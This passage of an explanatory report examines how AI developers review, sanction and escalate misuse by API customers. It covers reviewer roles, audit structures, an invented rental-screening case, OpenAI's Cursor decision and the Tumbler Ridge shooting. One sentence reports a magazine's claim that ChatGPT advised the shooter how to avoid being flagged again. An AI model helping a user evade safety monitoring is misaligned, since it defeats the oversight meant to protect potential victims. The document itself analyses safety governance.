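| Threat investigators | Trace groups across accounts | Logins, payments and traffic from many customers | Dramatic cases attract more credit than common fraud |
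| Subject experts | Judge technical danger, for example in biology | The full text and the customer's purpose | They may know or want to work with the people they assess |
| Account managers | Explain the customer's business and pass on questions | The contract and the customer's plans | Their pay may depend on what the customer spends |
| Legal and privacy staff | Check what the contract and the law allow | The evidence, and where the company stores it | Silence may carry less legal risk than action |
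| Security staff | Deal with stolen keys and break-ins | Login and network records | An investigation may expose their own mistakes |
| Internal audit | Test whether the others do their jobs | Access to all the records above | Auditors may grow close to the managers they examine |

An account manager has the most obvious conflict of interest, but also knows facts that a reviewer needs. If Pennyfield's traffic triples in a week, its account manager may know that Pennyfield has just signed up 60 schools. Account managers can sensibly be allowed to supply facts without having a vote in the review.

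According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff assess each flagged account or conversation, looking at the surrounding text and at behaviour over time. A reviewer can find a violation, pass the case on for closer review or dismiss it. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation that rates the risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI also reviews reports from users and outsiders, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*.

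TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes OpenAI as saying that "a small team trained on our usage policies" can ban accounts. OpenAI was describing ChatGPT users who threaten other people, so the same reviewers may not be able to ban a large API customer. OpenAI's account of the process also doesn't cover what happens if the sales staff object to a ban.

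Anthropic's Safeguards team includes policy, enforcement, threat intelligence and engineering staff, according to the company's Building safeguards for Claude. Google DeepMind researchers developed the probes used to look for cyberattacks on Gemini, so at least some of Google's detection engineering happens in a research laboratory. Their paper covers how to detect an attack, but not who at Google decides whether to suspend a customer.

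Microsoft describes its management in the most detail. Its Office of Responsible AI advises on high-impact uses, and employees called responsible AI champions help product groups apply the rules, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). Above them, a council led by the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, meets every quarter. Reports of faults and abuse go to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which received more than 11,000 in 2025 and opened full AI safety or security cases for just over 600 of them. Microsoft has also written incident playbooks on 13 topics so that its security, product and legal staff follow the same process.

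### Where the reviewers sit

Reviewers in one central safety team can apply the same standard to every customer and notice when a company rejected by one product team tries another. They also don't lose bonuses when a customer leaves. But reviewers who don't work closely on the product may misread what they see, and product managers may stop thinking about misuse if they regard it as somebody else's job.

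Reviewers who work inside product or sales know the customers better and can get a badly designed app fixed quickly. But they report to a manager whose success depends on growth. Two sales teams may also treat the same conduct differently, and neither has much reason to check how the other handles it.

Many banks divide responsibility for managing risk among three groups. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how AI companies could do the same. The managers who build and sell a product form the first line and own its risks. Risk, legal and compliance staff form the second line, which helps those managers and also checks and challenges them. Internal audit is the third line and tests the work of the other two.

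Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a way to divide responsibility for managing AI risks in general. If a company applied his proposal to customers, the head of the API business would be answerable for harm that Pennyfield causes with the model. A risk team would check how the business had handled Pennyfield, and auditors would check whether the risk team would have noticed a mistake. Schuett advises against splitting final responsibility between executives, because each may assume that the other is dealing with the problem.

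Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, describes internal audit as a specific unit that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. It could also be a contact point for whistleblowers. A reviewer whose manager told her to close a case against a big customer could take it to someone who doesn't work for that manager. Schuett accepts that auditors slow a company down, that managers can win them over, and that much depends on how good the individual auditors are.

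A team that reviews customers can be hard to place in either of the first two lines. Schuett counts legal and compliance staff as second line only if they advise and cannot make decisions. A safety team that can suspend customers is therefore partly first line, and someone else has to check its decisions. A developer may still prefer to give the team this power, because someone using a stolen account can do a lot of damage while the team tries to persuade the sales department to act. Internal audit should then examine the team's suspensions as well as the cases in which the business took no action.

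The three lines model is popular in other industries, but there is little evidence that it reduces harm. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75 per cent said that their organisation used it. Schuett found no high-quality studies of its effect on risk and calls his own case for the model theoretical. The evidence for internal audit on its own is a little better. In one survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units that had not had an audit, but the survey was small and measured only perceptions.

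Critics of the model point out that the second line may see only what the first line chooses to show it, and that several layers of checking can leave nobody feeling responsible. Both problems seem likely in customer review. If account managers write the summaries that the risk team reads, the risk team will learn about Pennyfield's good intentions but perhaps not about its traffic. Giving the risk team its own access to the records would remove much of the first problem.

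Developers appear to have adopted the arrangement only in part. In 2022 Schuett found internal audit functions at the big technology companies, including Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, but no sign that they or the smaller AI laboratories used the full arrangement. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) finds that independent checks still concentrate on narrow technical matters, with little evidence that they cover how a whole company is run or whether it follows its own safety framework.

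Microsoft's written commitments go further, because they subject its framework for dangerous capabilities to independent internal audit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Microsoft half marks for this, because it is unclear whether the auditors test how well the controls work or only whether staff follow the procedure. Microsoft scored nothing for a central risk function or for naming people who can challenge management about risk. The scores are based on the written framework, so they don't prove that the company lacks such people.

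### Microsoft's Sensitive Uses review

Since 2019, Microsoft has reviewed certain AI projects individually. A project needs review if its use or foreseeable misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, injure them physically or psychologically, or restrict their human rights. Microsoft's examples include computer-vision cameras in public places and a system that decides who gets healthcare first.

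Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes a review that begins when an employee submits a project through a central intake tool. A responsible AI champion then gathers the facts with the Office of Responsible AI and the team involved, and follows a set process to assess the effects on individuals and society. The champion also looks for guidance from similar past cases. If there is none, or the case needs more expertise, it goes to a working group of specialists. In one face recognition case, the champion worked with the account teams and the customers.

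Using past cases saves time and makes decisions more consistent. If Microsoft has already decided what safeguards one hospital needs before it uses software to help rank patients, a second hospital can get an answer quickly, and an account manager will find it hard to argue for weaker terms. But a mistake in the first decision can carry over to the second, so the reviewers need to reopen old guidance when a system turns out to cause harm.

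Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI defines and updates a category of restricted uses, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. In 2023, Microsoft claimed to have declined to build and deploy certain applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*.

The programme has handled more than 1,900 submissions since it began, including over 450 between July 2025 and June 2026. Nearly 30 per cent of that year's cases, or two to three a week, were custom products for particular customers. About a fifth of these were in healthcare and life sciences and a tenth in financial services. Microsoft doesn't say alongside these figures how many cases ended in refusal or major changes, so outsiders can't tell how strict the reviewers are.

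People can properly examine two or three customer projects a week, but that is a tiny part of Microsoft's business. The review depends on an employee recognising a sensitive project and submitting it, so a customer that simply buys access to a model and builds its own product may never be included. Like OpenAI's old production review, Microsoft's also can't show what a customer will do after launch.

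### A large customer, from flag to decision

Halden, an invented company, processes rental applications for some of the country's biggest landlords and pays an AI developer $8 million a year. Like OpenAI, the developer forbids customers from automating housing decisions without human review. According to Halden's system instructions, a member of staff checks every refusal.

The model scores each application and, if the score is low, calls a tool that emails the applicant a refusal. A detector flags that the tool reports the email as sent within three seconds of the model's answer, which leaves no time for anyone to check the answer. Dana, a frontline reviewer, reads 50 of these exchanges and finds the same pattern in 48.

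If Halden were a new customer with a small bill, Dana could suspend it herself. The developer requires more senior approval to suspend a large customer, because thousands of tenants are waiting for decisions and a mistaken suspension would be expensive. This rule is defensible, but harm from a large customer may continue for longer as a result. So the developer lets the head of its customer safety team restrict any customer immediately, regardless of how much it pays.

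The head of customer safety has the developer's system reject every request that would let the model use the emailing tool. Halden can still use the model to summarise applications. But Halden could have its own software read the model's scores and send the refusals, and the developer would see nothing wrong, so the developer also asks Halden for the staff records behind 20 particular refusals.

Halden's account manager passes on the request, along with a warning that the contract is due for renewal that month. Halden can find records for only three of the 20. It says a software update six weeks earlier removed the step at which staff approved refusals. The head of the API business accepts the explanation and wants to lift the restriction at once, but the head of customer safety wants proof that the step has been restored.

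Under the developer's rules, the head of the API business can't lift the restriction alone and has to take the disagreement to the chief executive. The chief executive can overrule the safety team, but only in writing, and internal audit receives a copy.

| Day | Who acts | Decision | What goes on the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Frontline reviewer | Opens a case | The rule, the 50 exchanges and how she chose them |
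| 2 | Threat investigator | Finds no sign of a stolen key | The accounts and logins examined |
| 2 | Head of customer safety | Blocks requests with the emailing tool | The reason, the contract clause and the likely effect on tenants |
| 3 | Account manager | Sends Halden the questions | The exact wording, and Halden's reply when it comes |
| 8 | Head of the API business | Asks to lift the block | The argument and the revenue at stake |
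| 9 | Chief executive | Keeps the block until Halden proves the fix | Written reasons, with a copy to internal audit |
| 15 | Head of customer safety | Restores full access | Halden's new staff records and a date for another check |

Recording the revenue from each customer lets an auditor check whether money affects the decisions. The auditor could take every case from the past year and compare the time from flag to restriction for the 50 largest customers with the time for everyone else. If the large customers took three times as long, the company would have to explain why. The pattern would be much harder to notice in a single case, because there is nearly always a good reason to give an important customer another week.

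It is unclear from the record what happens to the people Halden refused during those six weeks. The developer can't contact them itself, but it could require Halden to review those refusals as a condition of full access. That would help the applicants more than any punishment of Halden would.

### Choosing a sanction

Investigators need to decide whether a customer is likely to be a culprit, a victim or merely careless before anyone contacts it. Questioning a criminal reveals that the developer is watching, and the criminal may move to another account. Starting with a question made sense for Halden because it had a reputation to protect and had probably made a mistake.

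When a developer requires a fix, it should ask for something it can check. For example, the developer would need a test account to see whether Pennyfield tells pupils they are talking to an AI. It would also need to check again later, because the customer could remove the safeguard.

A developer can restrict a customer's access to stop one use without closing the whole account. It could withdraw the most capable model, limit the number of requests or require safety identifiers. Microsoft, for example, disabled some of its Israeli military customer's services and left others running. This approach works best when the harmful use is easy to separate from the rest. If the same feature writes both honest and fraudulent advertisements, the developer may be unable to block the fraudulent ones alone.

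Suspension stops the harm quickly, but innocent end users also lose the product, so it is easier to justify when the danger is immediate or when the product itself is the problem, as with FoloToy's bear. The developer should state from the start what the customer must do to regain access.

Termination makes sense when the developer no longer believes the customer's promises, or when the customer's whole business depends on the forbidden use. When OpenAI bans a user, it may also ban the person's other accounts and take steps to detect new ones. A company can be harder to keep out than a person because its directors can register a new one, so the developer needs to keep a record of who the directors were.

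Legal action is slow and expensive, and a civil claim may force the developer to disclose how it detected the misuse. But legal action can reach people who ignore bans. In 2025 Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit worked with police in several countries to break up a fraud network that used AI to target older people. Most developers have no comparable unit.

### Warning other developers

A banned customer can open an account with a rival the same day, so warning other developers may prevent more harm than the ban. Anthropic shared what it knew about the dating apps and the chikungunya platform. Developers can also cooperate through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

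The safest thing for developers to share with each other is a technique, such as a new jailbreak, because they can describe it without naming a customer. Internet addresses and payment details are more useful for finding the same group again, but they are more likely to identify an innocent person, especially if the group used a stolen card. A company's name is the most sensitive. If one developer wrongly reports Halden as dangerous and four others cut it off without investigating, Halden loses access to most of the market and might not learn where the accusation came from.

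A developer that receives a warning should therefore treat it as a reason to check its own evidence, not as a verdict. It should know how confident the sender is and whether the sender later changes its assessment. Lawyers will also want to review what the developers exchange, because privacy law limits the sharing of personal data, and competitors who agree to refuse the same customer may break competition law. Developers can still warn each other about a weapons programme, but these concerns are a good reason not to send a warning about Halden, which made a mistake and corrected it.

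### Appeals and published figures

OpenAI reviews its enforcement decisions again when people appeal. It aims to finish reviewing reports, appeals and complaints from users in the United Kingdom within 10 business days, though complex ones may take longer, according to OpenAI's *UK Online Safety Act*. Someone who uses a chatbot at home can tolerate a two-week wait, but Pennyfield could lose half its schools in that time.

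Large customers can appeal more easily. Halden has an account manager who can find the right person within an hour, while Pennyfield has only a web form. A developer could reduce the difference by giving every suspended business a named contact and a deadline for a decision, and by ruling on the most urgent appeals first. It could also restore limited service during the appeal, checking every answer before releasing it, unless the suspected harm is too serious to risk.

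An appeal is worth little if the person who made the decision also reviews it. A different reviewer should see the original evidence and anything the customer has added, and should be able to reverse the decision without asking the first reviewer. The customer also needs to know which rule it is accused of breaking, and roughly when. If the developer finds that it was wrong, it should remove the flag from the customer's record and withdraw any warning it sent to others, so that the mistake doesn't count against the customer in later reviews.

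The published figures don't show how often developers suspend API customers by mistake. In its 2024 report on content moderation under the European Union's Digital Services Act, OpenAI says it received no orders from member states under two of the Act's articles that year. That figure covers only government requests, so it doesn't measure API suspensions.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose. The average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. How people use the models after release was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36. Part of the fall may be because the researchers changed many of the questions and added companies since the previous edition, but some companies had also stopped publishing information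 they used to disclose.

Better figures on appeals would still not show how many bans were wrongful, because many innocent people never appeal and some guilty ones argue well. Suppose a developer bans 100,000 accounts, 4,000 of their owners appeal and 400 of them win. A tenth of the appeals succeeded and the developer reversed 0.4 per cent of its bans, but neither number is the share of wrongful bans. The developer could get a much better estimate by having a second team review 1,000 bans chosen at random, without telling them what the first team decided. It could then publish the results separately for businesses and individuals, since a wrongful ban on one business may affect thousands of people.

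### When OpenAI decided to drop Cursor

On 28 August 2026 OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a popular coding tool. SpaceX had completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company two weeks earlier. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. SpaceX now owned both Twitter and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. According to OpenAI, Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

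OpenAI cancelled Cursor's contract under a clause that gave it a limited time to do so after a change of owner. It didn't accuse Cursor of misuse, and it praised Cursor's team. Safety was part of its explanation, since it mentioned its responsibility for how customers would use its coming model, Astra. But it gave Cursor 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed, with the cutoff on 12 November. A developer that had found a customer helping people break into hospitals would cut it off sooner.

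The cutoff would also have let Cursor's users reach OpenAI's models with their own OpenAI keys or through a cloud platform, as International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reported. If their requests passed through Cursor's software, SpaceX might still have been able to collect the models' answers. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models served only about 5 per cent of Cursor's user traffic and that the company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure".

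OpenAI also had commercial reasons to act, since it sells its own coding tool, Codex. Its chief executive and Musk have also feuded for years. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision made access to models a competitive weapon and strengthened Codex. None of this shows that OpenAI's distrust was insincere, because a supplier can reasonably distrust a rival that has already broken its terms and also benefit from refusing to serve it.

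OpenAI then reversed its decision, extending Cursor's access on 12 November without setting a new deadline. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, under which Cursor, by then called Grok Build, keeps OpenAI's models and gets the GPT-6 family, including Astra. The agreement contains stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

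The new protections may have solved the problem that OpenAI described in August, since a company that distrusts a customer can ask for tighter terms. But Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* points out that OpenAI has given almost no details of the protections and hasn't explained why its position softened. Clubic also repeats unconfirmed conjectures from TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted to keep the revenue from a popular coding tool before going public.

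On the public evidence, this was mainly a contract dispute between rivals. OpenAI acted because of who owned the customer and what the customer's sister companies had done, and it settled the matter by negotiation. In Halden's case, the developer acted on evidence of what the customer itself was doing, and restored access once it had proof of a fix.

Developers are free to choose their business partners, but they should record commercial decisions as such, under a business executive's name. If a safety team signs off on removing a competitor, the next customer the team suspends for a good reason will suspect a commercial motive, and so may the other developers it tries to warn.

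## How serious cases reach senior management and the authorities

Halden's case reached the chief executive because two managers disagreed and the developer's rules required that it go there. Escalation means passing a case to people with more authority, inside or outside the company. Without a written rule, it depends on how worried a reviewer is and whether her manager wants to bring an executive bad news.

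### What an escalation rule needs

Late on a Tuesday evening, a user of Pennyfield's tutor writes that he is going to hurt a teacher on Friday. A classifier flags the conversation, and Dana, the reviewer who opened the Halden case, reads it. She needs to know whether to pass it on, to whom and by when.

The rule should start by listing the facts that oblige Dana to escalate a case. She should be able to see these in the text, such as a date or a threat against a real person. If the trigger is "serious concern", a nervous reviewer will escalate everything and a tired one very little. The threshold for escalating a case should also be much lower than for calling the police, because Dana's job is to get the case to someone with more expertise, not to settle it.

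Severity levels determine how fast a case moves and who decides it. They should reflect how bad the harm would be and how soon it could happen. Doubt about whether the threat is real shouldn't lower the level, because a one-in-twenty chance that someone is about to kill a teacher is still an emergency.

One named person should decide what to do about a serious case, with a deputy to cover nights and holidays. A committee can advise, but late at night its members may each wait for the others to act. Each decision should have a deadline, and a case that misses it should go automatically to the next most senior person. The decision-maker should write down the reason for each decision, especially a decision to do nothing, which would otherwise leave no record. If the person who raised the case thinks the decision is wrong, they should be able to take it to someone who doesn't report to the decision-maker.

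The levels below are an illustration, not any developer's actual policy.

| Level | Example | Who decides | Deadline | Who else must hear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Minor breach | A pupil keeps asking the tutor for insults about a classmate | Frontline reviewer | Five working days | The customer, if it continues |
| 2. Serious harm, but no danger to life | A customer's app writes fake bank messages | Head of customer safety | One day | Legal staff, and the bank |
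| 3. Possible danger to someone's life | A user describes an attack on a real person or place | Safety executive on duty, advised by a threat-assessment specialist | One hour | The police, if the executive decides to call them |
| 4. Possible danger to many lives | A user gets working help with a biological weapon | Chief executive or a named deputy | At once | The police, any relevant regulator, and the board's safety committee within a day |

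The threat against the teacher is a level 3 case, so Dana passes it on immediately and the executive has an hour to decide whether to call the police. If the executive decides not to, Dana can appeal to the chief executive's deputy that night, because an appeal that took until Monday would be useless.

### OpenAI's two paths

According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company handles serious cases under an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. A case can come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user's complaint, a regulator or the press. Staff assess whether it counts as an AI safety incident, rate its severity and notify the appropriate teams. Response teams investigate its cause and extent, contain it, and may later review what went wrong. They also work out whether the law requires a report and whether OpenAI should contact anyone outside the company even if the law doesn't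 require it.

OpenAI's plan covers a broad range of incidents, so one customer's misuse could qualify. But the public summary doesn't define the severity levels, list internal deadlines or identify who makes the final decision. The internal plan may well do all of this, but outsiders can't check.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a separate path for decisions about models. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, assesses a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards, then recommends whether to release it. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can act without the group's involvement. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

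Most misuse by customers would never reach this group. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A fraud ring or a person planning to attack a school falls far below that. A customer's case could still reach the group indirectly, because OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it finds evidence that they aren't working as expected. If someone got usable instructions for a pathogen past the biology monitor, the group would have a reason to review the safeguards. The group also has a fast track for risks of severe harm that develop quickly.

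| Step | One customer's misuse | Release of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Review under the usage policy | Yes | No |
| AI Safety Incident Response Plan | Yes, if the case counts as an AI safety incident | Only if an incident involves the model |
| Safety Advisory Group | Only if the case casts doubt on a safeguard | Yes |
| Company leadership | No published rule on when a case must reach it | Makes the final decision |
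| Board's Safety and Security Committee | Can ask for reports, but no published trigger | Oversees the decision |

Any OpenAI employee can report a possible breach of the Preparedness Framework under the company's Raising Concerns Policy. But a manager who decides not to call the police about a dangerous user hasn't breached that framework, so an investigator who disagrees with that decision would have to raise the objection another way.

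### Anthropic, Google and a test in India

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are also mainly about models. Anthropic's policy makes a Responsible Scaling Officer accountable for carrying it out and lets staff report breaches anonymously. Google's framework sets capability levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards. If a model reaches one of these levels and poses a serious risk to public safety that Google hasn't dealt with, the company aims to inform the appropriate government authorities. Because both documents address what a model can do, neither specifies who may report a customer to the police.

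A Florida woman faced charges in October 2026 after Anthropic's system flagged her conversations with Claude, a person reviewed them, and the company contacted the police, according to TechRadar's *You thought your ChatGPT conversations were private. The courts disagree*.

Escalation can also fail between two companies that share a model. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve important releases of OpenAI's technology. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. The New York Times reported this in June 2024, based on an account by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft first denied the report and later confirmed it. *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, describes how an OpenAI director heard about the test from an employee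 after a meeting of OpenAI's board at which Altman hadn't mentioned it.

The India test was an unapproved product trial, not misuse by a customer, but a customer's case could also go unreported to the joint board, which can review only what the partners bring to it. If Microsoft's staff find a dangerous customer using an OpenAI model on Azure, OpenAI may never learn of it unless the contract requires someone at Microsoft to tell a named person at OpenAI by a set deadline. The contract should also require that serious breaches be reported to both companies' boards, so that directors don't have to rely on a chance conversation to learn of them.

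### Tumbler Ridge

The best-documented failure to escalate a user's case to the police involved an ordinary ChatGPT account, not the API. OpenAI's vice-president of global policy gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canadian ministers (O'Leary, 2026).

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system detected an account that appeared to break its rules on violence. Human reviewers then considered whether it had broken the rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it, because the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

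On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Six of the victims died at the secondary school. After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users had missed, and gave that account to the police.

OpenAI has confirmed all of this except the details of the attack, which come from the police and the press. O'Leary didn't say when Van Rootselaar opened the second account. The date matters because a check on new sign-ups can't catch an account that existed before the ban.

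About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the flagged conversations, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Managers decided against it, and a spokeswoman told the Journal that the activity didn't show a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

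Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), which draws on the chat history and unnamed sources, reports that Van Rootselaar moved to the second account soon after the ban and kept discussing weapons and mass violence until the month of the attack. It also reports that ChatGPT advised her on how to avoid being flagged again. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions. If the report is right, the company had evidence in its systems for about eight months after it closed the case, some of it more worrying than what the reviewers had seen.

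The lawsuits also claim that the automated system flagged the first account for "gun violence activity and attack planning" (Claims Journal, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive, has denied that account, and no court has ruled on it.

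### Where the escalation went wrong

The detector and the first stage of human review both worked. The threshold for calling the police was a large part of the problem. OpenAI required a risk to be both credible and imminent, but people can plan an attack for months without naming a day. The attack came eight months after the ban, which suggests that the risk wasn't imminent in June, so a reviewer could have applied the rule correctly and still not reported the user who later carried out the attack.

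OpenAI has since made the rule more flexible, so a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will consider a referral. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account if it were discovered today. The company also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and regular reviews of the violence thresholds in its automated systems.

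According to the same letter, OpenAI began refining its criteria with outside experts "several months" earlier. The letter is dated 16 days after the attack, so at least some of this work probably came before the attack. If so, OpenAI might have caught its mistake by checking closed cases against the new criteria. O'Leary didn't mention such a check. A developer that loosens its rule for referrals should reopen the serious cases it closed under the old one, especially those its staff disagreed about.

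OpenAI also seems to have treated the ban as the end of the matter. A ban stops someone from using one account, but it doesn't change what they intend to do, and the developer can no longer see what they write there. When reviewers are worried enough to debate calling the police, the developer should search for the person's other accounts that day and again some weeks later. It could also ask an outside threat-assessment specialist for an opinion without giving the user's name. The developer can take both steps without being sure that an attack is coming.

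Nobody knows whether calling the police would have saved anyone. They might have filed the report and done nothing. But police can combine warnings from different companies. According to The Decoder, Van Rootselaar had also allegedly simulated a mass shooting on the gaming platform Roblox, and each company had only the evidence from its own platform.

In April 2026 Altman apologised to the town in an open letter. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) points out that the new referral rules are voluntary, that OpenAI can reverse them at any time, and that Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report threats. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said the commitments did not go far enough.

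### If she had been an API customer's end user

With a ChatGPT account, OpenAI would normally have the user's email address or phone number and the IP address of their device. If the same conversations had come through an API customer's app, such as Pennyfield's tutor, OpenAI would have a safety identifier at best, and the IP address would be that of Pennyfield's server. The police could do little with the identifier and Pennyfield's name.

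The developer would have to ask Pennyfield who the person was. Pennyfield could find her name and school in a minute, but only if someone was there to answer the phone at eleven at night. Developers could require every customer with a public product to provide a contact who is always available. Even then, a companion app that lets people join without giving their names might not be able to identify the person.

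The two companies would also have to agree on who calls the police. Pennyfield knows the pupil and can find the right police force, but it may never have assessed a threat before. The developer has trained reviewers, but they might not know the pupil's name or country. If the contract doesn't settle this, each company may assume that the other has called. The safest arrangement is probably for the customer to call the police with the user's details, and for the developer to check within the hour that the customer has called. If it hasn't, the developer would make the call.

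Judging the conversation would be harder as well. OpenAI's reviewers knew they were reading messages to a general chatbot. If the customer's app helped people write crime novels, the same words would be much weaker evidence. Under a zero data retention agreement, reviewers might have only an alert with a category and severity, and on some cloud platforms the developer would never have received the text.

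The user could also evade a ban more easily, by registering again with a new email address or switching to another customer's app. O'Leary's commitments concern conversations with ChatGPT, and she didn't explain how OpenAI would apply them to the end users of other companies' products.

### In court

The parents of a girl badly injured in a school shooting in Canada sued OpenAI in March 2026 (The Associated Press, *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting*, 2026). Seven families sued in federal court in northern California in April (Sagan, *Tumbler Ridge victims’ families sue OpenAI*, 2026), and thirty more suits followed in September. David Eby, then premier of British Columbia, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). British Columbia then sued too.

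By late November OpenAI and Altman faced 41 suits in the California court, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026). They have asked the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, to dismiss all of them. They argue, among other things, that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, covers conversations with a chatbot, and that OpenAI had no duty to warn anyone. California requires psychotherapists to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens, and one plaintiff, whose wife died in the attack, argues that OpenAI had a similar duty. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

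The comparison with therapists has some merit, since people tell chatbots things they would otherwise tell a therapist, and OpenAI employs people to read some of those conversations. But a therapist has met the patient and knows them, while OpenAI's reviewers had only text from one of hundreds of millions of users. The argument would be weaker still against a developer whose API customer ran the app, because that developer might not know whom to warn about.

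OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT is a constantly changing online service rather than a product, so the law on defective products doesn't apply. It adds that the account averaged about 30 messages a day from January to October 2025 and about three from November, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. This makes it less likely that anyone could have predicted the target, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI couldn't have reported a general danger, which its new criteria allow.

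The parties disagree about where to hold the trial. OpenAI argues that courts in British Columbia are best placed to judge a case about the province's police, schools and mental health care (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). British Columbia wants the case to stay in California because the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records are in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*). Judge Corley set a hearing on this for 17 December.

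She also planned to hear a request from the Wall Street Journal's publisher to open the records. OpenAI wants the full chat history to stay sealed, arguing that its release could affect the RCMP's investigation. The province and the school district have proposed blacking out only the sensitive parts of the history, which they say runs to more than 4,000 pages. The Government of British Columbia (2026) describes the June 2025 conversations as "explicit, flagged threats", while OpenAI maintains that it saw no credible and imminent planning. Outsiders can't judge this central dispute until the court releases the conversations.

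British Columbia's privacy commissioner is separately investigating how OpenAI used personal information and whether the chatbot's responses could influence behaviour. In September the commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents, and the company has asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The province's own lawsuit may depend on its new government. The outgoing attorney general, Niki Sharma, has called on the incoming premier to confirm that the lawsuit will continue, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026).

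### What the law requires developers to report

Three newer sets of rules require developers of the most capable models to report incidents by fixed deadlines. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and its Code of Practice, which developers sign voluntarily, sets deadlines. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

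| Rules | What a developer must report | Deadline | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53, urgent cases | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after learning that the model was involved | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
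| EU Code of Practice | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The same |
| EU Code of Practice | A death | 10 days | The same |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | The same |
| RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | New York State |

The American definitions are narrow. Under SB 53, critical safety incidents include injuries or deaths that result from stolen model weights or from a developer losing control of its model. They also include harm from a "catastrophic risk", which must involve a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. That definition also requires the model to have done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight.

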